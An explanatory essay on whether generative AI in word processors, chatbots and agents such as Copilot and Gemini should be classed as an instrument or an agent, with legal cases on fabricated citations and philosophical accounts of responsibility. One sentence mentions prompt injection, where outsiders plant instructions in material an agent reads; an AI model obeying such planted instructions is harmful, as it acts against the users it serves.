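# Instrument or agent: how generative AI in professional software should be classed, disclosed and overseen

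## Word processors, text generators and software agents

Generative AI is software that produces or transforms text, images, code or other content on request. It reached the general public in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and lawyers, programmers, editors, recruiters and researchers now use it in their daily work. Their professions disagree about how to treat it. Some people class it as an instrument, which a person uses for their own purpose and whose results count as that person's doing. Others class at least some of it as an agent, which pursues a goal by choosing among actions, so that using it resembles giving work to an assistant who has to be supervised.

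Courts met the disagreement early, in 2023, when lawyers in New York filed papers citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Several judges then began to require lawyers to report their use of AI, although a lawyer who files a brief, the written argument in a case, does not ordinarily tell the judge which word processor produced it. In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) asked whether a lawyer must disclose editing a brief with Grammarly, a program that corrects and rewrites prose and so falls somewhere between a word processor and a chatbot. They also predicted that word processors would soon contain generative AI, which has since happened.

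### Software that carries out commands

A word processor stores a document as a sequence of characters with formatting attached, and changes it when the user gives a command. Pressing a key inserts a character at the cursor. Selecting a heading and clicking "bold" thickens only those letters. A single find-and-replace command can change every "plaintiff" to "claimant", perhaps two hundred times, including inside a quotation where the change is a mistake. That result may surprise the user, but the command fully determined it, and the same command on the same document always gives the same result.

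Traditional spell check does slightly more than the user commands. It compares each word with a stored list, underlines any that are missing, and suggests listed words that differ by a letter or two. The user picks one or ignores them all. Autocorrect makes the change without waiting for the user to choose, using a table of common typos to turn "teh" into "the". But a person wrote that table in advance, and neither function can add a new sentence to the brief.

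### Software that generates text

A language model is a trained program that produces text piece by piece from learned probabilities. The pieces, called tokens, are short words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. For a request *c* and an output of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product of these single steps:

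P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far reads "The court should deny the motion because the complaint", and the model gives "states" a probability of 40%, "alleges" 35% and "plausibly" 15%, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. If the model randomly selects "alleges", every later probability depends on that word. Two runs of the same request can therefore diverge early and produce different briefs.

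The gap between request and result separates a text generator from a word processor more than randomness does. A developer can make the output nearly repeatable by setting the software always to take the most probable token, but the user still has not specified that output. One of Grossman, Grimm and Brown's example requests is "draft a complaint about a neighbor's noisy dog". From those eight words, a chatbot produces a complete complaint, which at 1,500 words would be about 2,000 tokens. The user chose the type of document, the subject and whose side to take, while the model supplied the legal theory, the order of the allegations, the remedy and practically every word.

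The same mechanism explains fabrication, in which a model presents false content, such as a non-existent court case, as fact. Training rewards text that resembles what people write, and a plausible citation resembles a real one. When Grossman, Grimm and Brown asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a dog-noise case from Tennessee, it cited a Texas Supreme Court decision on medical malpractice. When they asked for a newspaper article about that decision, it supplied one about neighbors and incessant barking. That model is long obsolete, and current ones do much better, often because they look things up first. Even so, Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, the documentation for a contract-review function in Word, warns that output, including citations, can be fluent and plausible but legally incorrect.

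### Software that acts in a loop

In computing, an AI agent is a product in which a model receives a goal and can take a series of actions toward it. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, distinguishes agents from generative AI by interaction. Generative AI turns an instruction into content using the information it already has, while an agent uses tools, observes the results and uses them to guide its next action.

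A surrounding program, which developers call a harness, runs the loop. It gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a case-law search, a file editor and an email account. The model still generates text, but some of that text is a structured request to use a tool, for example to search for certain terms or open a file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates its next request. The loop continues until the model produces a signal that the task is complete or the loop reaches a limit the developer or user has set.

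An agent is a text generator connected to software that executes its output. The user no longer lists the steps, and often could not, because each step depends on the result of the last. An agent can also correct errors. A programming agent that receives an error message can revise its code and try again, and Schneider reports that agents which retrieve outside information and verify their own work tend to fabricate less. However, an agent can change things outside the conversation. A bad paragraph in a chat window does no harm until somebody uses it, but an agent can send a bad email directly to its recipient.

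Schneider adapts a scale of autonomy from zero to four, on which generative AI is at level one and handles simple tasks on direct instruction. Agents carry out multi-step tasks with human oversight and intervention at level two, handle complex tasks with occasional guidance at level three, and operate independently at level four. The same product can be at different levels depending on how often its user intervenes.

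### One brief, made five ways

A lawyer's brief opposing a motion to dismiss a client's lawsuit can be produced in five ways, which illustrate how these mechanisms affect the person using them.

| The brief | What the lawyer chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| Typed with spell check | Every argument, authority and sentence; which spellings to change | Which words to underline and which spellings to offer |
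| Grammar corrected by AI | The arguments, the authorities and the original sentences; which corrections to keep | Small changes inside sentences: a comma, a verb, the position of a word |
| One paragraph rewritten by AI | The paragraph's point and first version; the instruction, such as "make this tighter"; whether to keep the result | New sentences, their order and emphasis, and what to leave out |
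| Whole brief drafted from a prompt | The side, the type of document and whatever facts the prompt contains; whether to sign | The structure, most of the arguments and authorities, nearly all the wording |
| Researched, drafted and filed by an AI agent | The goal, the accounts and files open to the agent, any limits on it | What to look for, which results to use, what to argue, when the draft is ready and when to file it |

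The software does a larger share of the work further down the table, but the stakes do not rise evenly with it. Grossman, Grimm and Brown point out that adding "not" or removing "only" hardly affects how natural a sentence sounds but can reverse its legal meaning. A grammar correction that moves one word could therefore do more damage than a rewritten paragraph of background facts. AI grammar correction may also look exactly like spell check on screen, with an underlined phrase and a suggestion beside it.

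The boundaries between the rows are also not sharp. A lawyer might write a three-page prompt that names each authority and states the point of every paragraph, and would then have contributed much more to the draft than the fourth row suggests. An agent might stop before filing and wait for approval. The lawyer would then decide whether the brief goes to court, but the agent would already have selected which cases the lawyer read about. It is therefore hard to tell from a product's name which row a given brief belongs in, and the products themselves have made classification harder.

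### All five in one program

By late 2026 a lawyer could produce most of these briefs without leaving Microsoft Word. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* describes a mode in which Copilot, the company's AI assistant, writes, edits and formats text directly in the open document. One sample request is to summarize the document and update a table with figures from an email. The user can undo the changes. In a shared document, when Copilot draws on the organization's data, it first shows a preview that the user must confirm. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice to customers, gives June 2026 as the start of a wider release. In that release, Copilot can also turn on Track Changes (which marks each edit for acceptance or rejection), manage comments and report its progress through multi-step edits.

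Microsoft's tools for contract work combine text generation with conventional word processing. In Copilot for Legal, released in October 2026, Copilot determines how a clause should change and Word applies the change as an ordinary tracked edit (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). The product grew out of an earlier tool, Legal Agent. *Word: Legal Agent in Frontier* (Chauhan, 2026) explains that Legal Agent follows fixed workflows and applies its edits through a deterministic layer, so a language model does not have to generate every revision. A lawyer reviewing the document sees a single edit, although it was partly generated and partly executed on command.

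According to Microsoft figures published by Ambrogi, more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 such edits in six months of early access and kept roughly seven in ten. Users evidently reject some suggestions, but the figure comes from the vendor and does not show how carefully anyone read the edits that stayed. The software is also starting to read edits for users. In April 2026, Microsoft published a sample prompt for having Copilot go through all unresolved tracked changes and comments and write a summary at the top of the document.

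Google has moved the same way, describing Docs, its online word processor, in April 2026 as "evolving from a traditional word processor into a collaborator" (Google, 2026). Its AI model, Gemini, writes complete first drafts from a prompt, drawing on the user's files, emails and chats and on the web. Only the user can see Gemini's suggested edits until the user approves them. In July, Google (2026) extended Gemini to margin comments. It can add comments on the user's behalf and draft replies to colleagues, and it may offer a reply unasked when the user clicks on a thread. One of Google's examples is a reply confirming that a product launch has approval, which is a statement of fact that a colleague may act on.

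Chatbots, meanwhile, have gained word-processing features. *Google brings richer document editing to Gemini on mobile and the web* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini app gained richer tools for editing documents in October. The Copilot app gained full Word editing in November, according to Microsoft (2026). The same app contains Cowork, an agent that plans and carries out multi-step work across a user's files, messages and meetings. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) explains that when a request typed into the chat window "needs more than an answer", Copilot offers to move it to Cowork. A user can thus switch from a text generator to an agent by accepting an offer mid-conversation.

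Some of the features that makers announce are not yet in ordinary use. *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Autopilot, an agent that keeps working in the background, was still going out only to early-access customers. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at the event and found 76 of them generally available. But functions for drafting, rewriting and delegating are already on sale, so "Did you use a word processor or an AI?" is a poor question to ask a lawyer, because many would truthfully answer "both" about a single program.

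### What the software is and how to treat its use

People who argue about whether generative AI is like a word processor often confuse two questions. The first is what the software is, including how it works, how much it decides and whether it can act. The second is how to treat its use, including who is responsible for the result, whom the user must tell and who has to check what. Someone who says "it's only a tool, so I needn't mention it" or "it's an agent, so its maker should share the blame" draws a conclusion about the second question from an answer to the first. Each argument needs a further premise connecting what the software is to how its use should be treated, and the disagreement is usually about that premise.

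Microsoft calls its contract tool an agent, but Chauhan's announcement makes users "solely responsible" for reviewing its output and deciding whether to rely on it, as they would be with an instrument. Vendors have an interest in assigning responsibility this way, and a disclaimer does not settle what a court would hold. Still, a tool can be an agent while its user remains responsible for the result. In a law firm, a junior lawyer who drafts a brief is an agent by any definition, yet the partner who signs it answers to the court for its contents, normally without saying who wrote the first draft.

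Disclosure may also be required for software that nobody regards as an author. In US federal appeals courts, the standard form for certifying that a brief meets the length and typeface rules has a blank for the name and version of the word-processing program. These details help the court check the word count and font.

How software works still matters to how it should be treated, because particular duties depend on it. A rule that lawyers must confirm the existence of every case they cite suits a brief drafted from a prompt, since sampling can produce a citation to a case that does not exist. That risk does not justify a rule covering anything described as "AI". Grossman, Grimm and Brown objected to some of the 2023 court orders because the orders could cover research databases whose AI features, in their view, carried no risk of fake citations. Checking a finished brief does little good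 if an agent has already filed it, so a lawyer using an agent has to set limits before the work begins.

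## What it means to call software an instrument

People who call generative AI "just a tool" are usually talking about responsibility. A lawyer who says this after using ChatGPT on a brief means that the lawyer is still responsible for everything in it. The phrase reflects the instrumental view of technology, according to which a device is a means to human ends and its user gets the credit or blame for what it does. This view works well for hammers and word processors, but philosophers disagree about whether it works for software that writes. Some of its defenders give reasons that have little to do with how the software works.

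### Means, ends and blame

In his 1950s essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger found the view that technology is an instrument in two everyday statements: technology is a means to an end, and technology is a human activity. The two go together because people set ends and find the means to achieve them. Heidegger thought this definition was plainly correct, even for modern machinery. A radar station is more complicated than a weather vane, but people built both for their own purposes, and the same is true of a language model.

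That definition normally comes with a separate rule about blame, which Bryson (2010) states in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. Damage caused by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, and any benefit is to the operator's credit. If the tool malfunctions because it was poorly made, the manufacturer may be at fault. Bryson, a computer scientist, applies this rule to robots, and counts any digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot. The title means that robots should be servants people own. People design, own and operate these systems, and they determine the systems' goals, even if only by specifying how a system learns.

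In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) divides responsibility between operator and maker according to control, because people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control. An operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the device will do in normal use, which lets the operator decide how to handle it. A candle has no manual, but everyone knows how candles behave. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is therefore responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because common knowledge about candles gave the user no reason to expect an explosion.

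User error and product defects are easy to tell apart in a word processor. A lawyer is responsible if their find-and-replace command alters a quotation, and the maker is responsible if the program corrupts the file on saving. Generative AI is harder to place. A citation to a non-existent case looks like a product defect to someone who expected a research service. But Microsoft, for one, warns of the problem, and few lawyers in late 2026 could say they had never heard of it. If a known hazard is part of normal use, catching the false citation is the operator's job. The trouble with this reasoning is that a maker could shift responsibility for almost any defect to its customers by printing a warning.

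### Dron's five attributes of a tool

Some critics object to the word "tool" itself. Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, uses it more narrowly than most people do. Dron, a professor who studies learning and technology, requires a tool to have five attributes:

1. It is an object, which may be physical, digital or even a procedure.
2. Someone uses it, or designed it, for a purpose.
3. It can extend the capabilities of an actor, typically a person.
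4. The actor may perform an organized action, or a series of them, with it.
5. Those actions change something other than the tool itself.

Whether an object counts as a tool depends on how someone is using it. When someone writes, the pen is a tool and the paper is not, because the writer uses the pen to act on the paper. The same sheet of paper becomes a tool when someone scoops up dirt with it.

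Generative AI seems to meet the first three requirements, but the fourth and fifth, which concern who performs the action and on what, are harder to meet. Dron gives the example of a dish sponge, which is a tool because a person washes dishes with it. Loading a dishwasher takes some skill, but the machine does the washing, so it is an appliance. Similarly, if one person asks another to pick up some shopping, the first person's powers of persuasion may be tools, but the second person does the shopping. Dron's point is that using a tool to get something else to act does not make that other thing a tool. A prompt is a tool for acting on a language model, but the model then produces the brief, so in this sense neither the lawyer nor the prompt has written it.

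Dron tentatively classes generative AI as a "metatool", something that uses tools to do a person's bidding. It differs from an ordinary appliance such as a dishwasher because engineers design what a dishwasher does with the dishes, whereas nobody designed the particular brief a model writes, and the person who prompted it cannot inspect how it came about. A sheepdog is a closer comparison, since the shepherd needs skill to direct it and the dog does the herding. But a sheepdog has wants of its own and does not normally use tools, while generative AI runs searches and writes code to carry out its user's intentions.

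The definition handles some cases oddly. Downes, who writes about online learning, asks whether pen and paper, taken together as a system, are not a tool. A more serious problem is that little follows from failing the test. Karl Marx drew a similar line in *Capital*, where a machine, once in motion, uses its own tools to do what a worker used to do. Yet nobody blames a dishwasher for broken plates or a power loom for spoiled cloth. Dron shows that the user of a text generator did less of the work than the word "tool" implies. That matters for credit, but it does not show that anyone else should be responsible for the result.

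The test's result also depends on how a program is used. Dron accepts file search on a personal computer as a tool because its results should be entirely determinate, and traditional spell check would pass for the same reason. A lawyer who asks a model to tighten a paragraph, compares the two versions and keeps a couple of phrases is still shaping the text, so this use comes close to passing, whereas a lawyer who requests a whole brief acts only on the model. Dron allows for this variation and adds that almost anything can serve as a tool if someone organizes its use in the right way.

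### The "just a tool" argument

In everyday professional debate the phrase carries a whole argument. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, uses it about AI in programming, and Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reports that commentators who call generative AI a tool mean that any harm depends on the user. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Tools have no ends of their own.
2. Responsibility for a result belongs to those whose ends the action served.
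3. Generative AI has no ends of its own.
4. Therefore the person who uses generative AI is responsible for the result.

A tool has no aims of its own, but it can serve the aims of people other than its user. Dron observes that Amazon's search is not mainly meant to help shoppers find what they want, since Amazon also uses it to push products it would like them to buy. Dron concludes that the search, if it is anyone's tool, is Amazon's.

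Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, gives the example of a landmine that soldiers bury and that kills a child who steps on it years later. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson, a philosopher of technology, says artifacts have "intentionality", meaning that designers have set them up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. A landmine is therefore not neutral, although it is not a moral agent.

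Software used for writing can also influence what its user thinks. Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, argues that by habitually calling AI a tool, universities disguise how much it guides students' critical thinking. Even the Oxford Internet Institute, which published a defense of the tool label, warns against growing dependent on the logic that tools encode. Heidegger worried that technology also changes how people see the world. Once engineers dam the Rhine to generate electricity, for example, people see the river as a supplier of water power. He therefore thought that the instrumental definition of technology, though correct, misses what is most important about it, and that regarding technology as neutral is the worst way to misunderstand it.

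An instrument can influence what its user does without being an agent. When Google Docs offers a ready-made reply to a colleague's comment, it makes that answer easier to send than others, much as a supermarket sells more of whatever it puts at eye level. The shelf has no aims, and the reply feature need not have any either. It is still literally true that tools have no ends of their own, but it does not follow that only the user's ends matter.

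The claim that responsibility follows ends is weaker, because people can be responsible for results that served nobody's ends. Someone who burns down a house with a candle wanted light, and a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message wanted to read the message. Both are responsible because they could have taken more care. The claim also fails when the person doing the work has ends of their own. A junior lawyer has such ends, including promotion, but the partner who signs the junior's brief still answers for it to the court.

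Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, gives a better account of what the partner owes. Johnson treats this responsibility as accountability, a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which may ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. Such relationships arise from norms and expectations, some of them formal, such as professional codes, and others part of the culture. A lawyer is accountable to the court before opening any software, so that accountability does not depend on a theory of what the software is.

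Whether generative AI really has no ends depends on what counts as having one. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, argue for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, that these systems cannot intend anything, because they calculate statistically plausible next words without awareness of what the words mean. Johnson's 2006 paper reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of action. On the standard account Johnson uses, behavior counts as action if it meets five conditions:

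- the agent has internal mental states, including an intending to act;
- an outward event occurs, such as a bodily movement;
- the internal states cause that event;
- the event has an outward effect;
- the effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet all of these except the requirement of mental states that include an intending to act. Two people can share every relevant belief and desire, yet only one picks up a gun and fires. Johnson attributes the difference to the intending, which she says comes from a person's freedom. Some computer systems behave unpredictably, but she replies that we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. She concedes that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, so readers who doubt that people have this kind of freedom will find her contrast between people and computers less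 convincing.

Other philosophers require less for agency. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) adopts a functionalist theory, which defines a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. On this theory, an agent needs states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to intervene when the two don't match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, plausibly qualifies because it represents the position on the board, aims to win and chooses moves accordingly. An AI agent told to get a brief filed might well qualify too, and it would then have an end in this thin sense.

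On Köhler's account, whether software has ends of its own hardly matters to the "just a tool" argument. Köhler calls software that has them a minimal agent, like an animal or a young child, because it can act but cannot bear moral responsibility. People use minimal agents as instruments all the time. A man who sets his dog on a neighbor is responsible for the bite, even though the dog was pursuing something. Sven Nyholm had proposed treating people and supervised AI systems as collaborators and applying the theory of shared responsibility. Köhler replies that current systems lack the capacities that acting together requires, and that ordinary responsibility for using an instrument is the better model. If so, the user of generative AI can be responsible even if the software has ends.

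The conclusion is therefore stronger than the argument for it, at least if it means that the user is among those responsible. It does not follow that only the user is responsible. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji agree that generative AI intends nothing, but they conclude that developers should be liable for the harm it does, because it is a product. They object to describing chatbots as agents because doing so draws attention away from the companies. Johnson also holds that designer, artifact and user are all at work when someone acts with a computer, and that moral evaluation should cover all three. People who agree that the software has no goals can therefore disagree about who should be liable when it goes wrong.

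### Results that nobody could predict

Matthias raised a more basic problem for the instrumental view. If people are responsible only for what they can control, and no one can control a machine's behavior, then it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for that behavior. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a bank of elevators in an office tower. The control software learns from traffic in the building, sending idle cars to a floor that hosts a conference and changing its behavior again when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, even with a proof that waiting times will improve in the long run. If it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can say that the software had altered its own parameters since installation and that nobody could have predicted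 this failure.

Matthias argues that requiring a person to check a machine's decisions can defeat the machine's purpose. He illustrates this with another example, a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. If every machine came with an expert to verify its diagnoses, nobody would need the machine. He also doubts that society will give such systems up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

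Matthias wrote in 2004 about machines that keep learning while they operate. His argument applies less directly to a language model drafting a brief, which generally does not retrain itself as it works. But the user still cannot predict the exact output, because the process is opaque and involves randomness, and agents make prediction harder. Krook argues that neither the developer nor the person who wrote the prompt can foresee everything an AI agent will do. The agent may make errors, or it may be subject to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads. When several agents and people contribute to one outcome, it is also hard to trace who decided what.

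The usual reply is that people choose to use such systems, and that this choice carries a duty. In her 2006 paper, Johnson imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns the most efficient way in. Its designer and user may eventually not know how it works. Johnson thinks they are no less responsible, because they are "engaging in risky behavior" by creating and launching a program they do not fully understand. They controlled whether to run the program at all, even if they did not control a particular infection.

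Johnson's 2014 paper also describes critics who reject the control condition outright. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, for example, point out that societies already hold people responsible for some outcomes they could not control, as under strict liability. Johnson's own objection is that Matthias conflates the decision to use unpredictable technology with the decision to accept that nobody answers for what it does. A society can make the first decision without making the second. If a responsibility gap does appear, Johnson argues, people will have chosen it, since no degree of technical complexity forces it on them. *Responsibility gaps and technology* reaches a related conclusion, that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility.

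This reply seems right about most professional uses of generative AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a brief cannot predict which citation will be false, but can foresee that one might be and look up every case before signing. That is enough control to make the lawyer responsible, just as drivers are at fault for driving on bald tires even if they cannot predict which one will burst.

The reply is weaker where the user had little choice or no means of checking. An associate whose firm requires a certain drafting product and allows twenty minutes to review its output did not fully choose to take the risk. Much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever selected the product and set the schedule. The rural clinic in Matthias's example is a harder case, because the staff cannot verify the diagnosis and refusing to use the machine may leave patients worse off. They would owe a misdiagnosed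 patient an explanation and perhaps compensation, but blaming them would be harsh. Some of the disagreement about responsibility gaps probably comes from using "responsibility" to mean both blame and the duty to answer. Matthias is persuasive about blame in such cases, but someone can still have a duty to answer, as Johnson persuasively argues.

### Describing a tool and treating something as one

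Bryson distinguishes describing something as a tool from saying that people should treat it as one. She asks which metaphor for robots is accurate and which is appropriate, where the second question concerns what people should build and how they should sell it. In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she emphasizes the second question. She argues that because societies construct both their artifacts and their ethical systems, determining the place of AI in society requires "normative, not descriptive reasoning".

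Her case for treating robots as tools is largely about incentives. When a train misses its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologize or arrange a taxi. The railway has saved on wages and reduced the service it is responsible for from what a person could reasonably provide to what a machine can. It also decides how much to spend on the machine. A law firm that could blame its drafting software for a false citation would have a similar reason to spend less on checking. This argument would hold even if the software were an agent in some philosophically defensible sense.

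*An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), published in *Contemporary Aesthetics*, makes a similar argument. It grants that AI seems not to fit fully into either category, and that philosophers could plausibly describe it as an agent of some kind. But it questions what they would gain by doing so, and recommends thinking of AI programs as mere tools, partly because that is more pragmatic.

A rule that treats generative AI as a tool prevents a lawyer from passing blame to the software, but it does not determine whether the client should know about the AI or how many of the citations the lawyer should read.

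Calling software an instrument can also make it harder for users to meet their responsibility for the work. Dron worries mainly that the word "tool" leads people to overrate their own part in the work and to expect more predictable results than they will get. A lawyer who thinks of a chatbot as a faster typewriter may accept full responsibility for a brief but check it only for typing errors, even though an invented case is the more likely problem.

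## What it means to call software an agent

People who find the word "tool" misleading often say "agent" instead, which is no clearer. Franklin and Graesser noted in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) that in ordinary English an agent can be someone who acts, or someone who acts in another's place with permission, as an estate agent does. Legal definitions develop the second sense, in which the agent acts for another person and is subject to that person's control. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly tried to define acting itself, and their definitions range from ones so strict that they may exclude all software to ones loose enough to include a thermostat.

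### Acting for reasons

In philosophy's standard account, an agent acts on intentions and for reasons. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the modern debate to Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*, in which an intentional action is one about which it makes sense to ask a particular kind of "why?" question, whose answer gives the agent's reason. Donald Davidson later analyzed a reason as a belief paired with a "pro-attitude" such as a desire. A lawyer who files a brief on Friday may want to keep the case alive and believe the deadline is Friday. On Davidson's account, the desire and belief must also cause the filing. If the lawyer's elbow hit the "submit" button, the lawyer would have the same desire and belief but would not have filed for that reason.

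A chatbot can fluently explain why it cited a case in a lawyer's brief, for example by saying that the facts are similar. But it generates that explanation the same way it generated the brief, so the explanation is weak evidence that any such reason caused the citation. Whether something else inside the system could count as a reason depends on one's theory of mental states. Johnson's view that computers lack intendings rules out software as an agent, whereas Köhler's functionalism might allow for an AI agent. In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) deny that current models are conscious or take part in creative work voluntarily. But they consider "puppet" too weak a word for software that improvises, and place it between a puppet and an actor.

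Some philosophers use different criteria, grounded in biology. On the enactivist account that Fourie describes, an agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer drawing the boundary. What counts as going well for it must depend on what it needs to survive. And it must actively regulate its exchanges with its environment. A bacterium plausibly meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros applied them to language models in 2025 and concluded that the models are not agents.

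### Agency at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, deliberately left minds out of their definition. They ask for three properties:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

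A system has these properties only relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer takes into account. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (Floridi, 2014) illustrates this with Menace, a device that Donald Michie designed around 1960 to learn tic-tac-toe. Menace consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds colored beads that stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random and plays that move. After each game, the operator adjusts the beads for the moves Menace played, removing them after a loss, doubling them after a draw and quadrupling them after a win. Good moves become more likely, and Menace eventually stops losing.

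Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond and make unpredictable moves, but doesn't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play change, so at that level Menace has all three properties and is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the instruction manual finds a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace does not adapt and is not an agent.

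Floridi argues that people who use commercial software are like the tournament spectators, because they cannot read the code. A lawyer using a chatbot is in much the same position. If the lawyer asks for shorter sentences, later replies have them, and the chatbot appears to have changed its rules, while an engineer sees the same fixed model processing a longer text.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, gives priority to the designer's view. It argues that when an unmodifiable table controls a program, the designer can see that the program is not a moral agent and bears full responsibility for what it does. This is a sensible rule for makers, who should not escape responsibility because their customers cannot see the mechanism. But the rule fits language models imperfectly because, although their parameters may stay fixed after training, no designer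 chose each value or can readily tell from the values what the model will write.

### Prediction as the test

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways people predict how a thing will behave. From the "physical stance", they use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the "design stance", they assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the "intentional stance", they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

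Dennett calls something an intentional system if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he calls the intentional stance, predicts its behavior reliably and in many different circumstances. On this view, being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict a chess computer. Critics could object that it works on anything, since we can correctly predict that a lectern will not move by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this prediction adds nothing to what everybody already knew about lecterns.

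Thermostats are harder to exclude, because treating one as wanting the room at 20 degrees does predict its behavior, although an engineer who understands the wiring has no need to. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case and holds that there is "no magic moment" between it and a system that really represents the world. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all, so describing the animal as seeking food captures something that a chemical explanation would leave out. A simple thermostat has one mechanism, which explains everything it does.

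*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that the level of description is central for Dennett, as it is for Floridi and Sanders. But Dennett insists that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

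The intentional stance works well for AI agents. If a court's website rejects a brief because the file is too large, a lawyer can expect the agent filing it to compress the file and try again. Nobody could predict this by inspecting the model's billions of parameters. The stance predicts fabrication badly, because a rational assistant that wanted to win the motion would not cite a nonexistent case when opposing counsel could easily expose it. Knowing how a model samples text is a better guide to that error. Dennett allows for such lapses and recommends switching stances when they occur, so a professional using these systems needs to understand both what they are for and how they work.

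### What programmers mean by "agent"

Computer scientists needed a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser compared about a dozen definitions and found no agreement. A 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as perception and output as action, every program qualifies. Pattie Maes, an early researcher on software agents, had a narrower definition, in which an agent senses and acts autonomously to achieve goals in a complex, changing environment.

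Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. An agenda that a designer built in counts as the system's own. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. An ordinary spell checker does not qualify for the same reasons, though they thought one that corrects errors during typing might. They accepted that a thermostat qualifies, and admitted that the definition probably covered too many systems to be useful without further conditions.

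Definitions for current products are narrower, since they require a language model that takes actions toward a goal. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) also distinguish agents in a stricter sense from workflows. In a workflow, the developer divides the task into steps and fixes their order in code, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next and which tools to use, based on the results so far. Microsoft's Legal Agent follows fixed workflows, so it may not be an agent in this stricter sense. Franceschelli and Musolesi stress that in either kind of system, even the model's "reasoning" is a prediction of what would follow the prompt and some keywords associated with thinking.

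### Between mechanism and mind

Some recent accounts try to say what is distinctive about generative systems without attributing minds to them. Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that the makers of ChatGPT and similar models have separated the ability to act from intelligence. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, points out that this depends on whether intelligence means only solving problems or also requires understanding. "Agency without intelligence" also describes much professional use poorly, because a lawyer who prompts a chatbot and corrects its draft contributes intelligence to the result.

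Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, proposes the term "structural agency". A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which Levin treats as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training gives this space a structure that reflects how people use language. Structural agency is the capacity to produce coherent, context-sensitive and non-predetermined output by moving through such a space, constrained by its learned structure rather than by explicit rules. Levin distinguishes it from both the intentional agency of a human creator and the mechanical causation of a thermostat.

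Levin gives three observable signs of structural agency. The output stays consistent with the patterns of the training data, it responds to the prompt and earlier context, and in general it does not match any single training example. Levin also distinguishes it from three neighboring concepts:

- A mechanism always gives the same output for the same input.
- A purely statistical process, such as choosing each word by how often it follows the last, exploits correlations without a learned space to move through.
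- A dynamical system evolves from its starting conditions, but a new prompt cannot reorganize it as it can a language model.

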